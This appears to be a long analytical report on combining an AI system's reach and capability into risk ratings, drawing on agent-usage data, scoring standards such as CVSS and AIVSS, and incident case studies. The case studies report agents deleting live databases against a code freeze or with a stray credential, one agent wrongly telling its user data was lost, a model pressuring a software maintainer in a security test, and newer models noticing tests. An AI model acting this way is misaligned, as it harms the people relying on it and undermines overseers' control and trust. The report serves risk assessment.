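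Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception, with more high-stakes tools than expected from this pattern.

Stein identified AI-assisted servers by traces such as a code change that names Claude Code as co-author, so this method misses AI help that left no trace. Even when AI helped write a tool, a person may still have thought of it, checked it and installed it. The 62% figure shows that human programming effort limits the supply of tools less than it used to, but it doesn't show that agents are widening their own reach.

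The download figures have larger problems. They count installations, not uses, so a server that someone installs once and uses ten thousand times counts once, while a tool that a developer installs on every new test machine counts repeatedly. Stein also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a browser server with twenty action tools adds twenty to the action total even if the agent only reads pages. In one registry, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so a few misclassified servers could shift the trend. The figures also omit private tools and the ready-made connectors in chatbots.

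For a study of reach, the most important gap in Stein's data is the lack of information about permissions. A tool that edits files counts the same on an empty test machine as on a bank's main server. The data are good evidence that developers want agents that can act, but they cannot show how much those agents can affect.

### What agents do with the tools

AI developers can see the tool calls that agents make through their APIs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 such calls by its customers' agents. Anthropic's model Claude scored each call for risk from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could do substantial harm). Claude also scored each call for autonomy from 1 to 10. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions.

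| Action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking whether a computer system is healthy | 1.1 | 8.0 |

These groups come from the extremes of the data, but they show that an agent can have little autonomy over a dangerous action and a lot over a harmless one. The scores are only useful for comparison. For example, a risk score of 2.2 looks low for financial trading, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

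About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes concluded that a person was involved when none was.

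Anthropic also examined complete sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that greater capability was not the only cause. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

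Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That can work well when an agent spends half an hour rewriting a program whose earlier version is easy to restore, but it works badly when an agent can do the damage in a few seconds.

Anthropic scored each API call separately and has no reliable way to join customers' calls into sessions. The analysis therefore can't detect harmful combinations of calls, such as the mail leak described earlier.

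### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation because Replit had no way to enforce it.

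The app used the same database for testing and live data, so an agent that could run tests could also delete the real records. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the records were permanently lost, but he recovered them by hand. Replit responded by giving each app separate development and production databases, which SaaStr believes would have prevented the deletion. Replit's documentation now describes agent sessions that connect to the development database.

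Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation so that it could give correct advice about recovery. The company had now restricted what the agent could change while expanding what it could read. Reducing every kind of access would not have fixed the agent's incorrect advice about recovery.

The other deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the live database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

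In one real incident, an AI agent gained network mobility through a stray credential. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this one covered the whole account. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete storage.

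The effect also depended on how the deletion was made. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo it, while the API carried it out immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Accounts conflict on whether the backups survived. The founder said that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased them too. Jarmak, describing what appears to be the same case, also reports that they were unrecoverable. Abdelwahab says that they only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. Railway's account is better evidence of the final outcome because Railway did the recovery, although the company has a reputation to protect. Even if Railway recovered everything, the design was at fault because one credential covered both the database and its ordinary backups, so the customer depended on the provider to recover the data.

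### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour outage that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool. Engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not yet require a second engineer to review such changes.

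Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the event affected one service, a tool customers use to track cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", arguing that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Amazon denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

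Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings, but its explanation is compatible with the newspaper's. The permissions made a deletion possible, and the tool's behaviour led to one. If Amazon is right that an ordinary script could have done the same damage, that supports assessing access separately from AI capability. The tool's behaviour still matters, because an engineer with the same role might not have deleted the system. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, which makes it harder for one engineer or tool to act alone.

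Three weeks later Amazon corrected the Financial Times again, this time about a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, as Quinn notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). Amazon says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer wrong advice from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Like the chat window in the running example, the tool caused harm only through a person, who in this case had wide access.

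### A theft and a security test

The deletions were accidents, whereas the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 was deliberate. Thieves took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking of Binance's own tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

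An attacker who hijacks a tool gains its access, so the tool's usefulness to a thief depends partly on its permissions, even if its owner has always used it safely. But narrower permissions would have stopped the theft only if the attackers had no other way in, and after months of preparation they might have found one.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The model's cyber safeguards were off during the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

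The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The problem was therefore more the model's propensity to attack than a lack of knowledge. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over fully to real work.

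### What would have prevented each case?

The table gives an answer to the same question for each case. These answers are judgments based on public accounts, several of which the affected companies wrote.

| Case | Less skill | Less autonomy | Less reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably not | Yes, with enforced approval for deletions | Yes, with a separate test database |
| PocketOS | Possibly; a weaker agent might not have used the token | Yes, if approval had covered the call | Yes, with a token limited to domains |
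| AWS | Probably not | Probably, with a second engineer's review | Yes, with a narrower role |
| Amazon's shopping site | No; better advice would have helped | No; a person already made the decision | Only by limiting the engineer's change |
| Binance | Unclear | Possibly | Only if the attackers needed the tool |
| UK security test | Possibly; a weaker model might have failed | Yes, if someone had reviewed each submission | Yes, with a sealed network |

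Reach does well in this comparison partly because removing enough access trivially prevents almost any harm, since a system can't damage what it can't affect. Autonomy gets a similar advantage from the table's assumption that a reviewer reads each request and spots the danger. The experienced Claude Code users who have turned approval off would not have seen the request.

A stricter question is whether the operator could have removed the access without stopping the work. Replit's operator could have, since the agent needed only a test database. PocketOS needed a token only for managing domains, and Amazon described the engineer's permissions as broader than expected. In these three cases, the excess access seems to have helped little with the task. The security test is harder to judge. A sealed network with simulated targets would have protected the software project's maintainer, but the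 institute might have learned less about how the model behaves on the real internet.

More skill does not consistently raise or lower the risk of harm. Less skill might have stopped the model in the security test, but more skill might have prevented the accidents. A better coding agent might have recognised that the volume held live data, or at least known that Lemkin could restore the records. A high capability score could therefore mean fewer accidents and more serious deliberate attacks. This is a reason to consider capability when assessing risk without treating the two as interchangeable.

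### Incidents without denominators

Comparing the risk of wide and narrow access requires the number of tool calls as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a monitor records 100 incidents, 90 from agents with wide access and 10 from agents with narrow access. If the first group made nine million tool calls and the second made one million, both had 10 incidents per million calls. If the first group made one million calls and the second made nine million, the rates were 90 and about 1.1 per million.

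The actual number of calls at each level of access is unknown, and agents with wide reach are probably also used heavily. Software work accounts for 90% of the server downloads in Stein's data and nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's. Average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week in a later Anthropic report. Coding agents would therefore appear in many incidents even if they were no more dangerous per task than other agents. Comparing years doesn't isolate the effect of reach either, because models became more capable while people were giving them more tools.

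Selection bias makes the comparison even less reliable, because published incidents come disproportionately from agents with enough reach to do visible damage. If an agent makes the same mistake as Replit's agent but deletes a test database on an isolated machine, its owner restores a copy and nobody writes about it. The two database cases also became well known partly because the companies' founders posted about them, whereas a bank might not disclose the same accident.

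Incident records also contain errors. The OECD's AI incident monitor uses AI to write some of its summaries. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Another entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, which Railway's account contradicts. A researcher who relied on these entries to judge severity would overstate the lasting harm in both cases.

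### Data that could separate reach from capability

Better records would follow a harmful request through three stages:

lasting harms per task = p × q × r

Here p is the number of harmful requests an agent makes per task, q is the share of them that its permissions allow, and r is the share of allowed requests that nobody stops or reverses in time. Skill and propensity mainly affect p, reach mainly affects q, and r depends on human oversight and whether the action can be reversed.

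Suppose a coding agent makes two harmful requests per 1,000 tasks. Its permissions allow half of them, and people reverse nine in ten of those. That leaves 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one lasting harm per 10,000 tasks. If a better model made half as many harmful requests, lasting harm would halve. If the company removed access to the live database and the share of harmful requests allowed fell from 50% to 5%, lasting harm would fall by 90%. Incident reports usually cover only requests that were allowed and whose effects weren't reversed, but a service can also log the requests it refused and the deletions customers undid.

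The three numbers can affect one another. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models broke rules more often when the official route was blocked, so a lower q could raise p. To check for this, a company could test two models, each with two sets of permissions, on a copy of its systems and assign tasks at random to the four combinations. If tighter permissions raised p for one model but not the other, the company would have to estimate the effect of access separately for each model.

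Ordinary product changes could provide similar evidence more easily. Replit said it would automatically move existing apps to separate databases. If it did so in batches, it could compare deletions in the apps it had moved with deletions in the apps still waiting, while both groups used the same model. Conversely, when a developer replaces a model and customers leave their permissions unchanged, comparing outcomes before and after the switch isolates the effect of the model.

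The necessary facts are often split between companies. Anthropic knows which of its models made a call but can see little of the system that receives it. Railway knows a token's scope and what the call deleted, but its API treated the agent's request like one from any other program. Researchers would need to join the two sets of records without exposing customers' data. They would also need a large sample, because at one lasting harm per 10,000 tasks, a million tasks would include only about 100. Harmful requests would be twenty times as common in this example, so researchers could assess the model much sooner by counting those, and could then measure separately how many the permissions stopped.

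## How can reach and capability be combined in one risk rating?

A hospital deciding which of its AI systems to review first would have to rank them, even if better records one day give separate scores for each system's reach and capability. The rule it uses to combine those scores can affect the ranking as much as the scores themselves.

Suppose the hospital rates three AI systems from 1 to 5 on both capability and reach: a very strong language model on a sealed research computer (capability 5, reach 1), a weak model that controls infusion pumps (capability 1, reach 5), and a middling office agent that handles staff email (capability 3, reach 3).

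| Rule | Sealed model (5, 1) | Pump controller (1, 5) | Office agent (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Product | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Higher of the two | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| One possible lookup matrix | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Adding the reach and capability scores lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other, so all three systems tie. Multiplying the scores ranks the office agent first, which makes sense for harms that need both capability and reach, such as sabotage. Taking the higher of the two scores ranks the office agent last, which makes sense if either property is dangerous by itself.

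All three rules assume that more capability means more risk. That is reasonable for sabotage but often wrong for accidents. If the hospital gives the pump controller a much better model, its product rises from 5 to 25, even though the new model would probably make fewer dosing mistakes. A lookup matrix avoids this because the hospital chooses a rating for each of the 25 combinations. The hospital could rate the pump controller 5 with a weak model, 3 with a competent one and 4 with one strong enough to get round its limits.

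Two other options don't produce a number. The first is a gate, which forbids reach above some level until the system has met a condition. For example, the hospital might require any system with reach above 2 to pass a safety test in the actual setting. The pump controller and the office agent would have to pass the test, while the sealed model could run without it. Utah's prescribing pilot applies a similar rule to autonomy. The hospital can use a gate to decide whether to connect a system, but not to decide which of two connected systems to review first.

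A profile reports both scores. It ranks one system above another only if that system is at least as high on both scores and higher on at least one. None of the hospital's three systems ranks above another by this rule, so the hospital has to use its own judgment to order them.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Like the efficacy levels, the scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. The hospital could relabel the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing any of its judgments. The sealed model and the pump controller would then each have a sum of 17 and the office agent a sum of 8, while all three would have a product of 16. The three would now tie under the product rule instead of the sum rule, and the office agent would no longer rank first under the product rule.

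If the labels ran from 0 to 4 instead, the pump controller would score 0 for capability, so its product would also be 0, and a machine that can kill a patient would be rated as having no risk. Taking the higher score depends less on the choice of labels, since the ranking stays the same as long as both scales use the same ones.

Arithmetic on the levels is justified when they stand for real quantities. If each step meant a tenfold increase in a factor of expected harm, adding the levels would be correct, because 10^a × 10^b = 10^(a+b). The three-way tie at 6 would then be a real tie. Nobody has shown that a step on any current scale of capability or reach works this way.

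### How CVSS scores reach towards a system

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a widely used standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. One of its inputs, the "attack vector", is a kind of reach because it records how close an attacker has to get. Version 3.1 gives it a weight of 0.85 if the attacker can work across a network such as the internet, 0.62 from an adjacent network, 0.55 with local access to the machine, and 0.2 if the attacker has to touch the machine.

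NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the calculation. For a flaw whose damage stays within one system, it is

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The standard therefore multiplies the factors that make an attack easy, then adds the attack's impact. If the impact is 0, the score is 0, however easy the attack. The table shows the score for a flaw that is simple to exploit, needs no password or help from a user, and gives the attacker full control of the system.

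| Attack vector | Weight | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.85 | 9.8 |
| Adjacent network | 0.62 | 8.8 |
| Local | 0.55 | 8.4 |
| Physical | 0.2 | 6.8 |

The weight falls by more than three-quarters between the top and bottom rows, but the score falls by less than a third, because the impact is a separate term that stays at about 5.9.

Like the US definition of a cyber device, these weights describe how an attacker can reach a system, not what the system itself can reach. Suppose an office agent can change every file in a company but takes instructions only at a terminal in a locked room. A flaw that an attacker could exploit only at that terminal would have the lowest weight. A public web page that displays the weather and connects to nothing else could have a flaw with the highest weight. The two kinds of reach are harder to separate for an agent that reads email, since anyone who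 can send it a message may be able to redirect everything it controls.

CVSS version 3.1 accounts for reach from a system mainly through a setting called scope. If the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, the formula adjusts the impact and multiplies the total by 1.08. Version 4, from 2023, drops scope. It keeps the four attack vectors but rates the impact on "subsequent" systems separately from the impact on the vulnerable one, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. The separate rating is closer to an AI system's own reach, but each subsequent impact can only be none, low or high, so it doesn't count how many systems the damage spreads to. FIRST, the international forum of security teams that publishes CVSS, says version 3.1's scores don't cover the number of customers affected or threats to life or property.

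Version 4 also replaces the formula with a lookup table. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes 270 groups of similar flaws, which experts ranked by comparing them. Software uses six intermediate ratings to find a flaw's group and then looks up the score, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*.

The older formula also came from expert opinion. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that the standard's maintainers sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity, chose a range of scores for each level, and then built an equation to fit. Mell and colleagues later asked 12 of the maintainers' experts to compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of those in the US national database. The equation's scores differed from the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with the experts by 0.13 points on average and 0.40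 at most. This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinions, but not that flaws with higher scores do more harm. The user guide includes a warning that the base score measures severity, not risk.

Anyone who rates AI systems could copy this method with much less work. Version 3 has 2,592 possible combinations of inputs, too many for experts to judge individually. Two five-point scales, one for reach and one for capability, have only 25 combinations, so a panel could rate each one without a formula.

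### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has proposed a score that adds the properties of an AI agent to CVSS. It is called AIVSS, and version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor rates ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full):

- autonomy, external tools, and control through natural language
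- use of context, unpredictability, and opacity
- memory between sessions, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification

The score then comes from two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

B is the flaw's CVSS version 4 score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and is normally 0.97. M is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. The uplift is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10.

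In one of OWASP's examples, malware feeds false readings to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's supply. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9, and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26, which raises the score to 9.2, in the "critical" band.

Reach enters this score mainly through the tools factor, which is 0 for read-only tools and 1 for broad, powerful ones. If the plant's operator made the agent's tools read-only, the factor would fall from 1 to 0, which by itself would lower the score only from 9.2 to 8.9. The CVSS score should fall too, because an agent that can't operate the pumps can't shut off the water. OWASP tells assessors to judge the impact on subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools. The tools factor adds points for the breadth of those same tools, so the score counts them twice.

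OWASP's lowest-scoring example shows that other factors can outweigh reach. An attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 and the tools factor is 0, yet the final score is 7.1, or "high". A low CVSS score leaves room for a large uplift, and much of the uplift here comes from the assistant's memory, opacity and unpredictability. OWASP's advice for such cases includes reducing the range of tools, but that couldn't lower this score because the tools factor is already 0.

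The bands also lose information. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores in all four bands, from low to critical, but their final scores are all high or critical. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, which limits it to 6.7 out of 10, so an agent with strong safeguards is rated at most "medium", even if it runs a waterworks. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional.

None of the ten AIVSS factors measures the model's capability, so replacing the water plant's model with a much better one would not necessarily change the score. AIVSS therefore combines reach with autonomy and several other properties, but not with capability.

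OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal and advises users not to average them or rank flaws within a band. The same caution should apply to the factors, because the formula adds them as if half a point of opacity equaled half a point of tool access. OWASP is also working on a decision tree, which would avoid this kind of arithmetic.

### What a risk matrix loses

The usual lookup matrix sorts hazards into bands of likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

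Suppose a hospital's risk matrix divides likelihood at 10% a year and severity at 10 and 100 patients harmed. One fault has a 9% yearly chance of harming 90 patients, so its expected harm is 8.1 patients a year. Another has an 11% chance of harming 11 patients, so its expected harm is 1.2 patients a year. Both are in the same severity band, but the second is in a higher likelihood band, so the matrix ranks it higher even though the first fault's expected harm is nearly seven times as large.

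Cox found that matrices do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the most severe hazards are the least likely, and that they can then be worse than choosing at random. This result doesn't automatically apply to reach and capability, but those are also negatively correlated when a careful organisation gives its strongest models the least access, as with the sealed model and the pump controller. A matrix of reach and capability might therefore be least reliable in the organisations that manage access best.

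More bands would reduce the errors but not remove them. A matrix is still useful when experts can rank broad combinations but can't put numbers on them. They shouldn't use it to decide between two systems near the same boundary.

### Tracing the path from cause to harm

In probabilistic risk assessment, assessors work out how a system would cause harm before they assign any scores. Engineers in nuclear power list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. The assessor starts from "aspects" of the system, which include its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and traces the causal paths from them to harm in society. Much of a system's reach falls under affordances, which matter only on the paths that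 use them.

The pump example shows why this helps. The invented figures below compare a weak model with a strong one on the same hospital network.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed per year by dosing mistakes | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Yearly chance that the model gets into other pumps and misuses them | Negligible | 0.0001 |
| Patients harmed if it does | – | 100 |
| Expected patients harmed per year | 0.01 | 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 |

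The totals are almost equal, but the remedies differ. Disconnecting the pump from the network would not change the weak model's expected harm, but it would reduce the strong model's from 0.011 to 0.001. A mechanical valve on each pump could reduce both. The calculation multiplies probabilities along each path and then adds up the paths, so extra skill can lower one term and raise another, which a single sum or product of two scores can't represent.

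The numbers are hard to estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an assessor can't break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid, and that the model may fail in ways nobody has listed. So they ask for estimates in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and for a written record of the evidence and assumptions. Even coarse bands can mislead, because errors multiply across steps. If a path has four steps and each estimate is ten times too low, the combined estimate is 10,000 times too low.

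An estimate with that much uncertainty may not rank systems any better than a matrix does, but it shows where the assessor could be wrong. A reviewer can dispute the claim that the model has a one in ten thousand chance of getting into other pumps, whereas it is hard to know what would refute a reach score of 3.

### Should autonomy be the main axis?

Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) would base the rating on autonomy instead. Their paper *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, written for the think tank interface in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels of AI agent. They argue that capabilities allow a system to act but don't determine its risk, which depends on where the system runs, how people interact with it and how much control the user keeps. They also think rules for specific uses work poorly for agents that can do many kinds of tasks.

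Soder and colleagues model their proposal on British law on self-driving cars. When a car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how it drives, and the manufacturer or software developer usually is. For AI agents, they would leave most liability with users at levels 1 to 3 and move it towards developers at levels 4 and 5. They suggest that strict liability, which applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution, might suit level 5.

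This is a sensible way to decide who should pay for an accident, because the person who controls a system is usually best placed to prevent one. It is less useful for estimating how bad the accident would be. Autonomy works well as the main axis for cars partly because cars have similar physical reach. Most weigh one or two tonnes and drive on the same roads at the same speeds, so the main difference between them is who is driving. The reach of AI agents varies far more. A closed-loop insulin pump and a program that sorts photographs may both act without asking anyone, but only the pump can kill its user.

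The classification also accounts for reach. Each level reflects how general the agent's functions are and whether it works in a closed system, a few approved domains or an open environment such as the whole web. Combining these factors in one level is a problem because they don't always increase together. The insulin pump has one narrow function and a closed environment, which suggests a low level, but it decides when to act, which suggests a high one. Soder and colleagues expect agents at levels 1 to 3 to be too limited for strict liability, so a pump placed there for its narrow function would be treated as relatively safe. An agent that can use the whole web but needs a person to approve every step is equally hard to place.

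Soder and colleagues recognise some of these difficulties. They note that measuring autonomy would require evidence about an agent's tools and deployment limits as well as its skill, and that no valid benchmark for this exists yet.

### Keeping a profile and setting thresholds

In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) propose keeping the dimensions separate and building categories on top of them. Their dimensions are authority over decisions, autonomy and accountability. They don't include reach, but the method would work with it. An organisation records where a system stands on each dimension, tracks how its position changes, and sets thresholds at which oversight changes. Lenders do something similar when they keep the same credit scores but raise the minimum score for a loan in a recession.

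Another of their examples is body mass index, which combines height and weight in one number and has thresholds at 25 and 30. Doctors can check the index against the health of very large numbers of patients and move a threshold that turns out to be wrong. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems with known reach, known capability and known harm, so a combined AI risk index could not be fitted to data.

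Adjustable thresholds have drawbacks. Engin and Hand warn that rules that change too often create uncertainty for everyone who has to follow them. A company could also press for a higher threshold as its product approaches the current one.

A profile can still lead to a firm decision if it comes with a gate. The hospital could require an independent physical limit for any system with a reach of 5, whatever its capability. It could also require any model with a capability of 5 to be isolated from the network until it has passed tests for sabotage. Neither rule depends on adding or multiplying the scores. The pump controller would need the valve, and the sealed model would already meet its condition.

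### When one tool raises both scores

Any rule that combines the scores risks double counting. Suppose a tester checks whether the office agent can carry out a payment fraud. Without a payment tool, the agent fails and gets a capability score of 2. With the tool, it succeeds and gets 4. The hospital then raises the agent's reach score from 3 to 4 because it can now make payments. The product of the two scores rises from 6 to 16, although the model is no more skilled. If capability had stayed at 2, the product would be 8.

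*The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025), published by the company Scale AI, describes a matrix with the same problem. Its three axes are the user's intent, the system's responsibility and the model's agency. Access to financial systems raises responsibility, and adding a web browser turns a "tool" into an "agent" on the agency axis. Giving a model a browser logged in to a bank account would therefore move it up both axes.

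Some tools, such as a browser, add both skill and reach, and a rating that ignored either effect would be too low. The hospital can separate the two by testing every model in a sandbox with the same standard tools, including a simulated payment system, and using the result as the capability score. It would then score reach from the connections the agent actually has. Adding the payment tool would change only the reach score, because the capability test already included a simulated version.

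### Splitting an agent to lower its score

A threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. Suppose a company has an agent with a capability of 3 and a reach of 4, because it can read confidential mail and write to outsiders. Multiplying the two gives 12, and the company requires a full review at 10. A manager replaces the agent with two others, one that reads mail and one that sends it, each with a capability of 3 and a reach of 2. Each scores 6, so neither needs a full review. But if the first agent saves its summaries in a folder that the second uses, confidential information can still get out.

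Connected agents can be rated as one system, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do for agents that share a high-risk purpose, but the rule has to limit which connections count. Nearly everything in a company is connected somehow, so a rule that combined every agent with access to the shared drive would give them all the same high score. It would also remove a good reason to split agents. If the agent that reads data and the agent that sends it can't exchange information, splitting them has removed the leak and their lower scores are correct.

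An assessor can tell the two cases apart by having the company put a harmless marked document in the mailbox, along with a message designed to get it sent outside. If the document gets out through the sender, the two agents need a joint score. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since a cleverer message might have worked, so the company should also check that no folder or other channel links the agents.

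### Updating the rating when reach changes

A combined rating goes out of date whenever either of its parts changes. OWASP calls for a new assessment after significant changes in the threats or material changes such as new tools, models, memory or outside connections. It also calls for reassessment as part of regular reviews, and asks assessors to consider how the parts interact.

A new payment connection might raise the office agent's reach from 3 to 4 and the product of reach and capability from 9 to 12. A better model a month later might raise capability from 3 to 4 and the product to 16. Anyone can recalculate the rating if the hospital keeps the reach score up to date and the developer does the same for capability. If the hospital has stored only the number 12, it can't tell which of the two scores the new model affects.

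Reviewing every change would be impractical for an agent that gains and loses permissions several times a day. The hospital could instead rate the widest access the agent can get without a new decision by someone with the authority to refuse. An agent that can request any folder on a drive and always gets it would be rated as having access to the whole drive from the start. Opening another folder wouldn't change its rating, but connecting the drive to the payment system would.
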